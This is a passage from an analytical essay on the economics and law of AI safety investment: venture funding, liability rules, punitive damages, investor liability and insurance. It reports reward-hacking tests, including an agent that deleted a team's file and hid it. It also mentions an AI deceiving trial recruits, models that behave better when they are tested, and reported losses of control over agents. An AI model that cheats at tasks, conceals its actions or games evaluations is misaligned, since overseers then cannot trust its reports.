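The grades are also a weak substitute for data on spending. None of the index's 37 indicators measures the share of money or computing power that goes to safety, although some cover technical safety research and support for outside researchers. Ten concern how much a company discloses and what it says in public, and one of these gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer it. A secretive company could be spending more on safety than its grade suggests, but its secrecy would make that impossible to check.

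### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Test results measure what models do rather than what companies publish. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings. Gray Swan ran each variant of each scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

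The table combines rates from Gray Swan with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

| Company | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
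| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both grew on money from outside investors, made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Google has no venture fund waiting to sell its stake, yet its best model in the table cheated about twice as often as Anthropic's best and ten times as often as OpenAI's best. If venture funding were the main cause of unsafe models, the order should be roughly the reverse. Cheating rates also differ almost eightfold among Google's models, so much of the variation must come from something other than ownership.

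None of this shows that OpenAI spends more on safety than Google. A company might reduce cheating cheaply with a better training method, or spend heavily on one that fails. Customers also dislike agents that delete their files, so preventing cheating is partly safety work that helps sales.

Gray Swan also tested protection against chemical and biological weapons, which matters more to outsiders. Attackers seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded in 1.4 percent of attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9 and 6.2 percent. Google's model again did worse, which is more evidence against a simple link between venture funding and weak safeguards. OpenAI might still have done better with more patient investors.

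### When rivals can copy safety research

Two other causes could keep safety spending low at any company, whoever owns it. One is that competitors can use safety research without paying for it. If a developer finds a better way to detect fraud and publishes it, every other developer can adopt it.

In the worked example, the tests for the likely moderate harm save the exiting investors $18.75 million of expected liability. Suppose the tests also produce a method that a similar rival can copy for free. The two companies' investors would together save $37.5 million, while the direct cost would still be $10 million. But the company that runs the tests would save no more than before and would still lose $6.25 million. Its investors would benefit from holding their shares for longer, but they would not receive any of the rival's savings.

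By keeping its research secret, the company could preserve its advantage, but the rival's users would be less safe. Companies may also publish research to attract staff or influence industry standards. It is therefore uncertain how much copying reduces safety spending in practice, but copying probably matters more for long-term research than for tests of one company's model.

### Tsoy's model of a developer and its business customers

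*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how a related problem affects a model developer and the companies that build on its model. For example, several travel agencies might use the same developer's model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancelled trip, it damages the agency's reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce such errors by collecting more data for safety training.

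They act in a fixed order:

1. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. It negotiates an access fee with each agency separately.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

To find what each will do, Tsoy starts with the last step and works backwards, since a developer choosing its investment has to anticipate the fees and sales that follow. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

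a + b / (F + P^ρ)^β

Here, F is the agency's safety data and P is the developer's. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, and b sets the cost of the remaining errors. The exponent β controls how fast more data reduces errors, and ρ, between 0 and 1, controls how well the developer's data suits the agency's work. If ρ is 0.5, the developer needs four times as much data to contribute twice as much.

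An agency with fewer errors has lower costs and can take customers from its competitors. Winning them benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five agencies, β of 1 and services that are halfway to being interchangeable, their level of safety training under Tsoy's formulas is 53 percent above the industry's most profitable level.

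In the same example, though, the agencies' level is about 3 percent below the one that is best for the companies and their customers together. Tsoy also leaves direct harm to consumers out of the main measure of welfare, and counting that harm would presumably justify more safety.

The developer's investment, by contrast, helps all the agencies at once, but it has already paid for the data when it negotiates the fees, and each agency keeps part of the benefit. If fees are a fixed subscription, the developer captures half the benefit, and ρ is 0.5, then it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, provided the agencies are still adding training of their own. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the developer to do more, but they negotiate one by one. The developer has more reason to invest when there are more agencies, because it can charge each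 of them for the same work.

A minimum standard for the agencies changes nothing if they already exceed it. A standard above their current level increases total safety training, and the developer does not respond by investing less. A minimum standard for the developer also never reduces the total, although the agencies may do less themselves. Very strict standards can leave so little profit that agencies stop using the model or the developer leaves the market.

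The model has no investors who sell early, so the developer's underinvestment does not depend on venture funding. But it leaves out catastrophic risk, and in the main version only the agencies bear direct losses from errors. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and a single developer with no competitors. The results are more useful for mistakes that customers notice than for rare, large harms.

### When a weak safety rule backfires

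In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that brings a general-purpose AI system to some level of safety and another company that then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. They find that if only the second company has to meet a minimum safety standard, the developer may leave the safety work to it.

In a small example using the paper's simplest formulas, each unit of safety in the finished product earns 2 units of revenue, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding 0.5 units costs 0.25.

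| Rule | Added by the developer | Added by the second company | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The finished product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The developer's model must also reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Without a rule, the developer earns 1.0 and spends 0.25, for a profit of 0.75. Once the second company must reach a safety level of 0.9, the developer can add no safety and still earn 0.9. The rule therefore makes the product less safe. The second company accepts this because it still makes a profit of 0.09. A standard for both companies prevents the developer from doing nothing and raises safety above the original level.

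In a numerical example with three companies that adapt a developer's AI model, Laufer and colleagues found that a standard for these companies alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a standard for the developer prevented this.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. When the companies bargain seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on how to share revenue before the developer invests, so the developer gains nothing by saving the second company work. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate afterwards, and the second company can pay a higher fee if it needs to do less training of its own. Before setting a standard only for companies that adapt models, a regulator should therefore find out whether developers can charge more for a safer model.

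### Competition between developers

Competition among the travel agencies increases safety because their customers notice errors, but competition between developers can reduce it when safety work delays a release. Without the $15 million lost to rivals in the worked example, the exiting investors would gain $8.75 million from the tests for the likely moderate harm and would approve them. A permanent owner would approve them even with that loss. Either the early exit or the competition can therefore look like the decisive cause, since removing either one gets these tests approved. For the rare large harm, the investors would still lose $7.5 million from the tests without any competition.

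*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers during a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make models more capable. The first to finish has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys the value of all three.

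The racing developers finish in 18 months. If they all had to follow one common pace that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. Gan also tries a starting risk of 25 percent.

Developers in this model race mainly because they want the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates more than 90 percent of the gap between a 75 percent risk and a 4.1 percent risk. The contest accounts for less of the gap when the disregard for others' losses is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent with the lower starting risk.

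The developers in Gan's model have no investors who want to exit, so competition alone could make them rush. But the model may overstate the effect of competition. Gan sets the strength of competition so that the developers spend half their computing power on capability research. At that pace, another month of delay would reduce the danger by 8.3 points, on a scale where 139 points correspond to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Impatience and disregard for others' losses explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, and Gan attributes the rest to competition.

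The 0.75 figure assumes a discount rate of 3 percent a year, or 0.25 percent a month, multiplied by three because each developer counts a third of the danger. An investor who wants 20 percent a year discounts at about 1.5 percent a month. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 4.6 points, more than half of the 8.3. Part of the effect attributed to competition in the model could therefore come from investors' impatience, and the model contains no data that could separate the two.

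A safety budget also has a limited effect if nobody slows down. In Gan's model, making all three developers devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety while they keep racing lowers the risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent. One developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

### Where the computing power comes from, and when

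In the separate study of how a developer divides its computing power, Gan asks whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from capability research or from customers. The developer starts with 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. A regulator wants the lowest chance of catastrophe, but customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, and no advance in capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

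If customers give up the computing power, the developer can raise safety's share to 14.8 percent throughout the period, and the risk falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Using more of that computing power early reduces the risk to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. The best schedule starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety and returns to 5 percent when capability is halfway to its endpoint. Early research helps more because its results protect every later model. Customers also lose less, because the developer still has few computers and its models are less useful to them. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent.

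Two companies could report the same average share of spending on safety, yet one could protect people much less because it spent the money too late. A study of venture funding that recorded only annual averages would miss this difference.

Taking computing power from capability research also slows progress, which leaves more time for safety research. But it delays when the computers used for capability research can serve customers. In the main scenario, Gan finds that the developer loses less by taking computing power from customers if they would get more than 63.5 percent of all computing power after the takeoff period. Below that level, the developer should slow its capability research as well.

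The answer also depends on the starting shares. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent, slowing it is cheaper regardless of what customers could use later. Anthropic's figure of at least 73 percent is above that threshold, but it includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

All of these numbers depend on an invented relationship between safety research and danger. Gan models one regulated developer with no investors or profit motive, and assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. In one variant where the danger continues, the chance of catastrophe stays above 99 percent even with the extra safety research. The model is therefore more useful for showing why timing matters than for setting a budget, and it cannot show whether a venture-funded developer would choose a worse schedule than another developer.

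### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

Other industries have many comparable projects with known delays, which AI does not yet have. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Budish, Roin and Williams studied trials of cancer drugs. A company usually patents a drug before testing it on patients, so the patent runs during the trial. Researchers may learn within about a year whether a drug extends life if the cancer kills quickly. They may need more than a decade for an early-stage cancer, which leaves the company little time to sell the drug without competition.

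Companies ran fewer trials for cancers that patients survive longer. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded trials. Companies were more willing to invest in slow-moving blood cancers, for which regulators accept earlier signs of success, such as blood tests. These comparisons make it less likely that companies ran fewer trials simply because slow-moving cancers were harder to treat. Budish, Roin and Williams estimated that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

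The finding supports the general claim that private companies neglect work whose benefits come late. It is weaker evidence about venture funding, because patents also expire for companies whose owners never sell, and large drug companies carried out much of this research. Safety work also differs from drug development because its main financial benefit is often avoiding a lawsuit rather than selling a product.

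The example of blood cancers suggests a way to shorten the wait. If a test at release reliably predicted later harm, investors and buyers could reward safety work before any harm occurred. Gray Swan's cheating rates might be such a test, but someone would first have to show that models with low rates later cause less harm.

### Nursing homes and restaurants after a buyout

Evidence on owners comes mostly from *private equity* funds, which usually buy whole, established companies with borrowed money and sell them after several years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), the economist Atul Gupta and three colleagues studied what happened when such funds bought American nursing homes.

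The homes might attract healthier or sicker patients after a sale, so simply comparing death rates would mislead. The researchers instead used distance, because patients tend to choose a nearby home. Living closer to a home owned by private equity makes a patient more likely to go there but should not make the patient sicker. Using distance in this way, they found that private equity ownership raised deaths among short-stay patients by about 11 percent. The homes also employed fewer nurses per patient.

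Here a change of owner did reduce safety, and staffing is close to a direct measure of safety spending. But the deaths occurred during the stay or within about three months of it, long before most funds would sell, so the early exit does not explain the result well. A better explanation is pressure to cut costs where patients cannot easily judge the quality of care. Also, unlike private equity funds, venture funds usually own only part of a young company and want it to grow fast, so they have less reason to save on staff.

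Private equity does not always have this effect. Bernstein and Sheen's *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (2016) found that restaurant chains in Florida committed fewer health violations after a buyout. The improvement was concentrated in branches that the chain ran itself, where the new owners had more control than in franchises. A restaurant with a dirty kitchen can quickly lose customers, so even a short-term owner has a reason to clean it. An AI company can similarly lose a business customer if its agent deletes the customer's files, but it does not lose the business of a fraud victim who never used its model.

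## Making companies and investors liable for later harm

People defrauded with an AI company's model can sue the company, even if they never used the model themselves and so have no business to take elsewhere. The risk of these lawsuits gives investors a reason to pay for safety tests. How strong that reason is depends on what victims must prove, how much the company can pay, and whether victims can recover money from people who have already sold their shares.

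### What a claimant must prove

Negligence is the usual rule for accidental injuries, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, expects it to protect few victims of AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he explains that a claimant must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Current US law does not count deciding not to build or release the system as such a precaution. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, its developer may therefore owe nothing for the harm it causes.

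Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. For example, Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that someone whose neighbour's pet tiger bites off their hand can claim compensation even if the neighbour took reasonable precautions. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a high risk of physical harm however careful people are. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and release of unpredictable AI systems the same way.

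Strict liability also applies to defective products. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over deaths, self-harm and addiction that it blames on ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI was negligent because it tested ChatGPT too little and failed to warn users. For strict liability, it argues that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and that a safer design was feasible. It also asks for *punitive damages*, which a court can add to the victim's compensation.

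| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took less than reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Naming a precaution that would have worked |
| Strict liability for a product | A defect in the product caused the injury | Showing that a chatbot is a product with a defective design |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is uncommon and very dangerous even with care, and that danger caused the injury | Persuading a court that AI development belongs in this group |
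| Punitive damages | A valid claim, plus malice or recklessness | Finding out what managers knew |

Under every rule, the claimant must still trace the harm to the company. The rule for dangerous activities might also exclude fraud, the likely moderate harm in the worked example, because fraud causes no physical injury.

Weil's first reform doesn't change the example's results, because the example already assumes strict liability. It would matter more if it replaced a negligence rule under which many victims lose their cases. If only half of the victims could prove their case, regardless of which tests the company had run, the exiting investors would lose $15.6 million on the tests for the likely moderate harm, instead of $6.25 million.

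### Charging for a disaster that has not happened

Strict liability does not help when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024) proposes making the company pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller injury that reveals the same danger. In one example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives some, who fall ill and sue. If releasing the system also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the company would owe punitive damages equal to a millionth of the value of that loss. At $10 million for each of eight billion people, the damages would be $80 billion.

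When there are several claimants, each receives

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that no lawsuit could compensate. CP is the claimant's compensation, and CT is the total compensation the company could expect to owe for all the smaller injuries. EP measures how far preventing the claimant's kind of injury also reduces the larger danger. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the danger, EP is 1, and if they reduce the danger by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all the smaller injuries.

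The rare large harm shows how the formula works. The company could pay $200 million of the $2 billion, leaving $1.8 billion unpaid. The harm has a 5 percent chance of happening, so N is $90 million. Suppose the same fault also has a 50 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident, so CT is $5 million. If the accident happens, its victims receive $90 million × 10/5, or $180 million, in punitive damages. Since the accident happens half the time, the company expects to pay $90 million in punitive damages, which equals the missing liability.

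Now suppose the tests cut both risks by two-fifths, to 30 percent for the accident and 3 percent for the disaster. Expected punitive damages fall by $36 million, from $90 million to $54 million. Adding the $4 million the tests already saved in ordinary liability brings the total saving to $40 million, which equals the full reduction in expected harm. This leaves out compensation for the small accident itself.

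If the small accident had only a 10 percent chance, the punitive damages would have to be $900 million, but the company has only $200 million. Weil accepts that the method works badly when developers expect few such accidents. The result also depends on how a court measures CT. Weil suggests using the harm the system has actually done. In this example, that would be $10 million instead of $5 million, and the company would expect to pay only half of what it should.

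N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil proposes that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each one how likely the system is to be capable of it and, if it is, how likely it is to do it. The total is a lower bound because it omits dangers that nobody thought of. Courts would judge the risk by what the company knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. If models recognise tests and behave better during them, even an honest estimate would be too low.

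A company might also prevent small, visible accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. The EP term is meant to discourage this, since an injury adds little to punitive damages if preventing it would not also reduce that risk. But a jury would have to estimate how much preventing the injury would reduce the risk, which safety researchers cannot yet measure.

Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt such a rule. Courts have never based punitive damages on harm that did not happen, and they cannot announce a new rule before a suitable case reaches them. A legislature could also require insurance.

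Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. But Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. Weil concedes in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, that liability does not work well for races between developers. If one company's progress makes its rivals hurry, a court cannot reasonably hold that company liable for the harm the rivals then cause.

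### Why investors usually do not pay

These rules make the company liable, while limited liability protects its shareholders. Courts occasionally disregard that protection (*piercing the corporate veil*), mostly in companies with a few closely involved owners. Hou cites a study that found no case of a court doing so for a public corporation.

According to LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* (2026), owners are not liable merely because they gave their company too little money to pay its victims. Millon, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, proposes making owners of dangerous businesses liable if they provide neither reasonable insurance nor cash reserves. That might apply to a startup's investors if a licensing deal pays them out and leaves little for later victims.

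A venture fund also protects its own investors from liability. Even if a court ordered the fund to pay, claimants could normally collect only what the fund still had, and an old fund may already have paid out everything to its investors.

### Which owners should be liable

Scholars have argued about removing this protection for four decades. LoPucki traces the debate to a 1985 article in which Easterbrook and Fischel defended limited liability. One of their concerns was *joint and several liability*, under which a victim can demand the full damages from any one owner. Someone with a few hundred dollars of shares could then owe billions, and investors would have to track their fellow shareholders' wealth.

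Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991 that each shareholder should instead pay a share of the company's unpaid damages in proportion to their shareholding. If the rare large harm occurred, the company would leave $1.8 billion unpaid, and the invented fund, which owns a fifth of the shares, would owe $360 million. That is more than the $240 million it collected from all ten of its companies. The proposal would therefore have little effect on such a fund unless its pension funds and other limited partners were also liable.

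Proportional liability could also require hundreds of thousands of lawsuits against the shareholders of one large company. Mendelson suggested in 2002 that only controlling shareholders should have unlimited liability. LoPucki builds on this idea but would base liability on actual control, whether or not the person in control owns shares.

Under LoPucki's proposed federal law, whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act would be liable, even if the injury came later. If a company wrongfully released a dangerous model in year eight and its controller then sold their stake that year, the controller would still have to pay for an injury in year ten. Hou gives a reason to hold the earlier owners liable. By the time a harm becomes known, the company may have new investors, managers and technology, and making the newcomers pay does nothing to reward care at the time of the release.

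However, this law might not reach most venture funds. In the invented company, the founder owns four-fifths of the shares and would probably count as the controller, while the fund could press for an early release without controlling the company. But unlimited liability would give the founder more reason to resist that pressure. At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters but a trust generally elects most directors, so a court would first have to decide who is in control.

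### The worked example under new liability rules

The law could remove the liability cap by making owners pay for harm beyond what the company can afford. Separately, it could keep investors liable after they sell. The results show how much the exiting investors as a group gain or lose from the tests, in millions of dollars.

| Liability rule | Rare large harm | Likely moderate harm |
|---|---|---|
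| Present rule | −22.5 | −6.25 |
| No liability cap | 0 | −6.25 |
| Liability follows sellers, cap remains | −21 | +5 |
| No cap, and liability follows sellers | +15 | +5 |

With the cap removed but no other change, investors only break even on tests for the rare large harm, because they still count just 62.5 percent of the $40 million reduction in expected harm. Removing the cap doesn't change their incentive to test for the likely moderate harm, because the company could already pay for that harm. Liability that follows sellers is enough to get the tests for the moderate harm approved, but investors want both sets of tests only if both changes are made.

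These results assume that the investors can pay. If the cap moved from the company to a fund with no money left, the figures for the rare large harm would barely improve.

### What full liability does to the size of a business

Liability can also make a useful business too small. In Hou's simplest model, an investor chooses the scale of a business, Q, and the probability s that it causes no harm. Safety costs C(s) per unit of scale, and an accident costs outsiders d per unit. The business produces benefits F(Q). The investor keeps a share μ of them and pays a share λ of the harm:

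Value to society = F(Q) − C(s)Q − (1 − s)Qd

Value to the investor = μF(Q) − C(s)Q − (1 − s)λQd

The investor adds safety until a little more would cost as much as the liability it saves. With full liability (λ = 1), that level of safety is best for society. But an investor who pays for all the harm and keeps only part of the benefit will build too little. The next table applies these formulas with invented inputs of d = 8, C(s) = 5s², and F(Q) = 12Q − Q²/2.

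| Benefit kept | Harm paid for | Safety (s) | Scale (Q) | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | 0.4 | 5.6 | 20.2 |
| Half | All | 0.8 | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| All | Half | 0.4 | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| All | All | 0.8 | 7.2 | 25.9 |

Full liability gives the best possible result if investors keep all of the benefit. If they keep only half, it doubles safety but shrinks the business so much that society loses. Users of AI probably receive a large part of its benefits, which is a reason for caution about full liability, though competition between developers weakens that reason.

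### A duty to check before investing

Another approach is to require investors to examine a company properly before investing. In *Due Diligence Dilemma*, Aran and Packin (2025) studied such checks after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had raised more than $2 billion from well-known investors despite poor bookkeeping and weak protection of customers' funds.

One proposed explanation for weak investor checks is "proxy due diligence", in which a fund relies on the presence of other respected investors instead of making its own enquiries. In a busy market, a fund that asks many questions may lose the deal and get a reputation for being slow. Skipping the checks can even be sensible for the fund's limited partners, because one large success pays for several failures. Employees and customers may trust the company because they assume its investors examined it.

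The law rarely punishes venture capital funds for poor due diligence. In *When Venture Capital's Speed Runs Ahead of Its Due Diligence*, Aran and Packin explain that fund contracts often limit a general partner's liability to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An outsider who sues the fund usually has to prove that it had a special advisory relationship with them, or that it knew of the wrongdoing or deliberately ignored it. FTX's customers made similar claims in a class action against Sequoia Capital and two other investors, alleging that the firms lent FTX credibility and either failed to investigate it or overlooked the warning signs.

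Aran and Packin nevertheless advise against strict mandatory checks, which could make venture investing too rigid and drive startups to other sources of money. They prefer non-binding guidance from the US securities regulator, a voluntary industry code, software that speeds up checks, and prosecution of the worst cases.

Their subject is fraud, but a code could also have funds ask AI companies if they have tested whether their models can help with cyberattacks. Funds would ask this just before investing, when they have the most influence. A voluntary code would not raise the company's liability cap or make sellers pay, but it could help if later buyers used the answers to adjust their offers.

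### Money held back or reclaimed after an exit

Holding back part of the sale price is simpler than suing investors later, because the money has not yet been paid out to them. If the AI company sells for $1 billion, a 10 percent holdback sets aside $100 million, enough to pay for the likely moderate harm in full. The investors gain $5 million from the tests if the holdback lasts until every claim has come to light, but lose about $0.6 million if it ends early enough to miss half of the claims that appear after the exit. They break even if it covers about 56 percent of those claims.

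The same $100 million would do little about the rare large harm. It would add to the $200 million the company can pay, but improve the investors' result only from −22.5 to −21. Even the whole sale price would cover only half of a $2 billion harm. A holdback is also hard to arrange in a stock-market listing, where investors may sell over many months to buyers they never meet. Lock-ups keep investors exposed to the share price for a while, but end whether or not a claim is likely.

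Reclaiming money after investors have received it is harder. *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* (Strauss and Cable, 2026) describes a case in which a former employee and shareholder of Teespring, a struggling startup, won a judgment against the company. He alleged that it had sold its assets in a deal that benefited its investors and left it insolvent. In 2023, he sued one of those investors, Hydrazine Capital, a fund affiliated with Altman. To hold the fund liable, he had to allege that it took part in wrongdoing, with claims such as aiding fraud and civil conspiracy. A stranger injured by a company would face the same difficulty if its investors had simply sold their shares at a good price.

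A law could let claimants reclaim exit proceeds without proving wrongdoing. In the invented fund, $212 million of the $240 million went to limited partners, so a pension fund might have to return money years after using it to pay pensions. Reclaiming the general partner's $28 million of carried interest would be easier but would recover much less.

### The case against suing investors

Strauss and Cable doubt that venture funds should face broader liability. They examined lawsuits from 2014 to mid-2025 and found that about 25 percent of the active venture firms in their sample had been involved in at least one. Large, established firms were more likely to face lawsuits than small or new ones. The number of cases rose roughly in line with venture activity and did not jump after scandals, which suggests that claimants often sue firms because they have money.

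When courts restrict one type of claim, lawyers turn to others. Business claims such as fraud and unjust enrichment made up about a third of the total. These claims are often hard to win, but a judge may not be able to dismiss them before a costly exchange of evidence, so a fund might settle even a weak case.

Strauss and Cable argue that broad liability would force a complete rethinking of venture investing, which relies on many risky investments, light supervision and tolerance for failure. They would hold a fund liable only if it took actual control of a startup or did something culpable itself. LoPucki also ties liability to control, but he would make a controller pay for the company's wrongs generally, while Strauss and Cable defend courts that demand a closer link to the fund's own conduct.

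Their figures do not show how funds would respond to claims from injured strangers. Securities fraud, breach of fiduciary duty and business fraud are mostly claims by people who invested in a startup or dealt with it. Venture capital has grown rapidly alongside a good deal of litigation, but a wave of billion-dollar injury claims could have a very different effect.

Full liability would probably reduce startup funding. In the case of the rare large harm, investors would still face $60 million in expected liability after paying $25 million for the tests and the delay. Under the present rule, they skip the tests and bear only $6.25 million. The reform would cost them about $79 million more, or 8 percent of a $1 billion sale price, and some startups would no longer be worth funding. LoPucki replies that limited liability attracts money only to the extent that companies leave their victims unpaid.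 The best response draws on Hou's model: a business whose benefits go mostly to other people may deserve some help.

Another objection is that small shareholders cannot supervise a developer. A pension fund with a thousandth of the shares has no say in whether tests continue for three more months. LoPucki's law would not make such investors liable. Proportional liability would, but only in proportion to their holdings, and they could respond by paying less for shares in careless companies if they had reliable information about safety.

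Owners might also transfer shares to holders who have few assets or are based in countries that do not enforce American judgments. Joseph Grundfest raised this objection to proportional liability, and Hansmann and Kraakman defended their proposal against it in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* LoPucki would require controllers anywhere in the world to accept the authority of US courts, and would bar those who did not pay from doing business in the United States. That threat is strongest against a company that needs American customers.

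An investor who cannot pay for all the harm can choose a scale closer to what is best for society than one who can. In one of Hou's numerical examples, the best scale for society is 16.5. An investor with 40 units of wealth, who can pay for all the harm, chooses 8.2. An investor with 20 units, who cannot, chooses 14.2 and about the same level of safety. But this result depends on the chosen numbers, and Hou finds that poorer investors can also take too little care.

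### Whether the lawsuits against OpenAI reach investors

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27.

California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so the total depends on how many violations the court counts. Eighty violations would cost the defendants a combined $400,000, and a million would cost them $5 billion. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI,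 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The defendants are OpenAI Group, the for-profit business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent that governs it. The case therefore includes a controlling owner but no venture fund. Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Altman, alleging that he personally pushed out one model without enough safety review. Texas also sued the company and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

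Eight more states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the lawsuits share lawyers and large passages of text. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading consumers and endangering children, and that some want to restrict self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI shares human values. The article does not mention any investor being sued.

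Investors who still own shares would lose money indirectly if OpenAI had to pay large penalties. Staff who have already sold shares would keep their money, since none of these states is known to have demanded it.

One private lawsuit does name investors. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, named Microsoft and 20 unidentified OpenAI employees and investors as defendants, Fortune (2025) reports. The estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. Because this claim rests on what Microsoft knew and did, it would not help a victim hold a fund liable for merely owning shares and selling them.

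## Charging for risk in advance through insurance, bonds and taxes

A lawsuit comes after the harm, and by then the venture investors may have sold their shares. If a company has to pay for the risk when it releases a model, it pays while the investors still own shares, so they bear the cost. If the charge is $50 million for a risky model and $20 million for a safer one, the owners save $30 million at once by choosing the safer model, even if the harm would have appeared only after they sold.

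A government could impose such a charge in four forms. Under *compulsory insurance*, the company must buy a policy that pays its victims. With a *bond*, the company deposits money, which it gets back if no harm appears by a set date. Under a *capital requirement*, it must keep a minimum amount of its own money available for claims. With a *risk tax*, it pays the government an amount that rises with the measured danger of its systems.

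| Form | Who sets the price | Who holds the money | When the holder releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, under a regulator's supervision | The insurer | After a valid claim, to victims |
| Bond | The government, which sets the deposit | A bank or public agency | After a harm, to victims; otherwise to the depositor when the term ends |
| Capital requirement | A regulator, which sets the minimum | The company | After a valid claim, to victims; otherwise when the requirement ends |
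| Risk tax | The government | The treasury or a public fund | Whenever the state spends it; the company gets nothing back |

### One premium for the whole harm

Suppose an insurer covers the whole harm in the worked example and charges a single premium at release, equal to the expected harm. For the rare large harm, the premium is $100 million without the tests and $60 million with them. The tests and the delay cost $25 million, so the investors gain $15 million by testing. For the likely moderate harm, the tests cut the premium from $50 million to $20 million, and the investors gain $5 million. A law that removed the liability cap and kept sellers liable would produce the same results, but someone would have to find the sellers years later.

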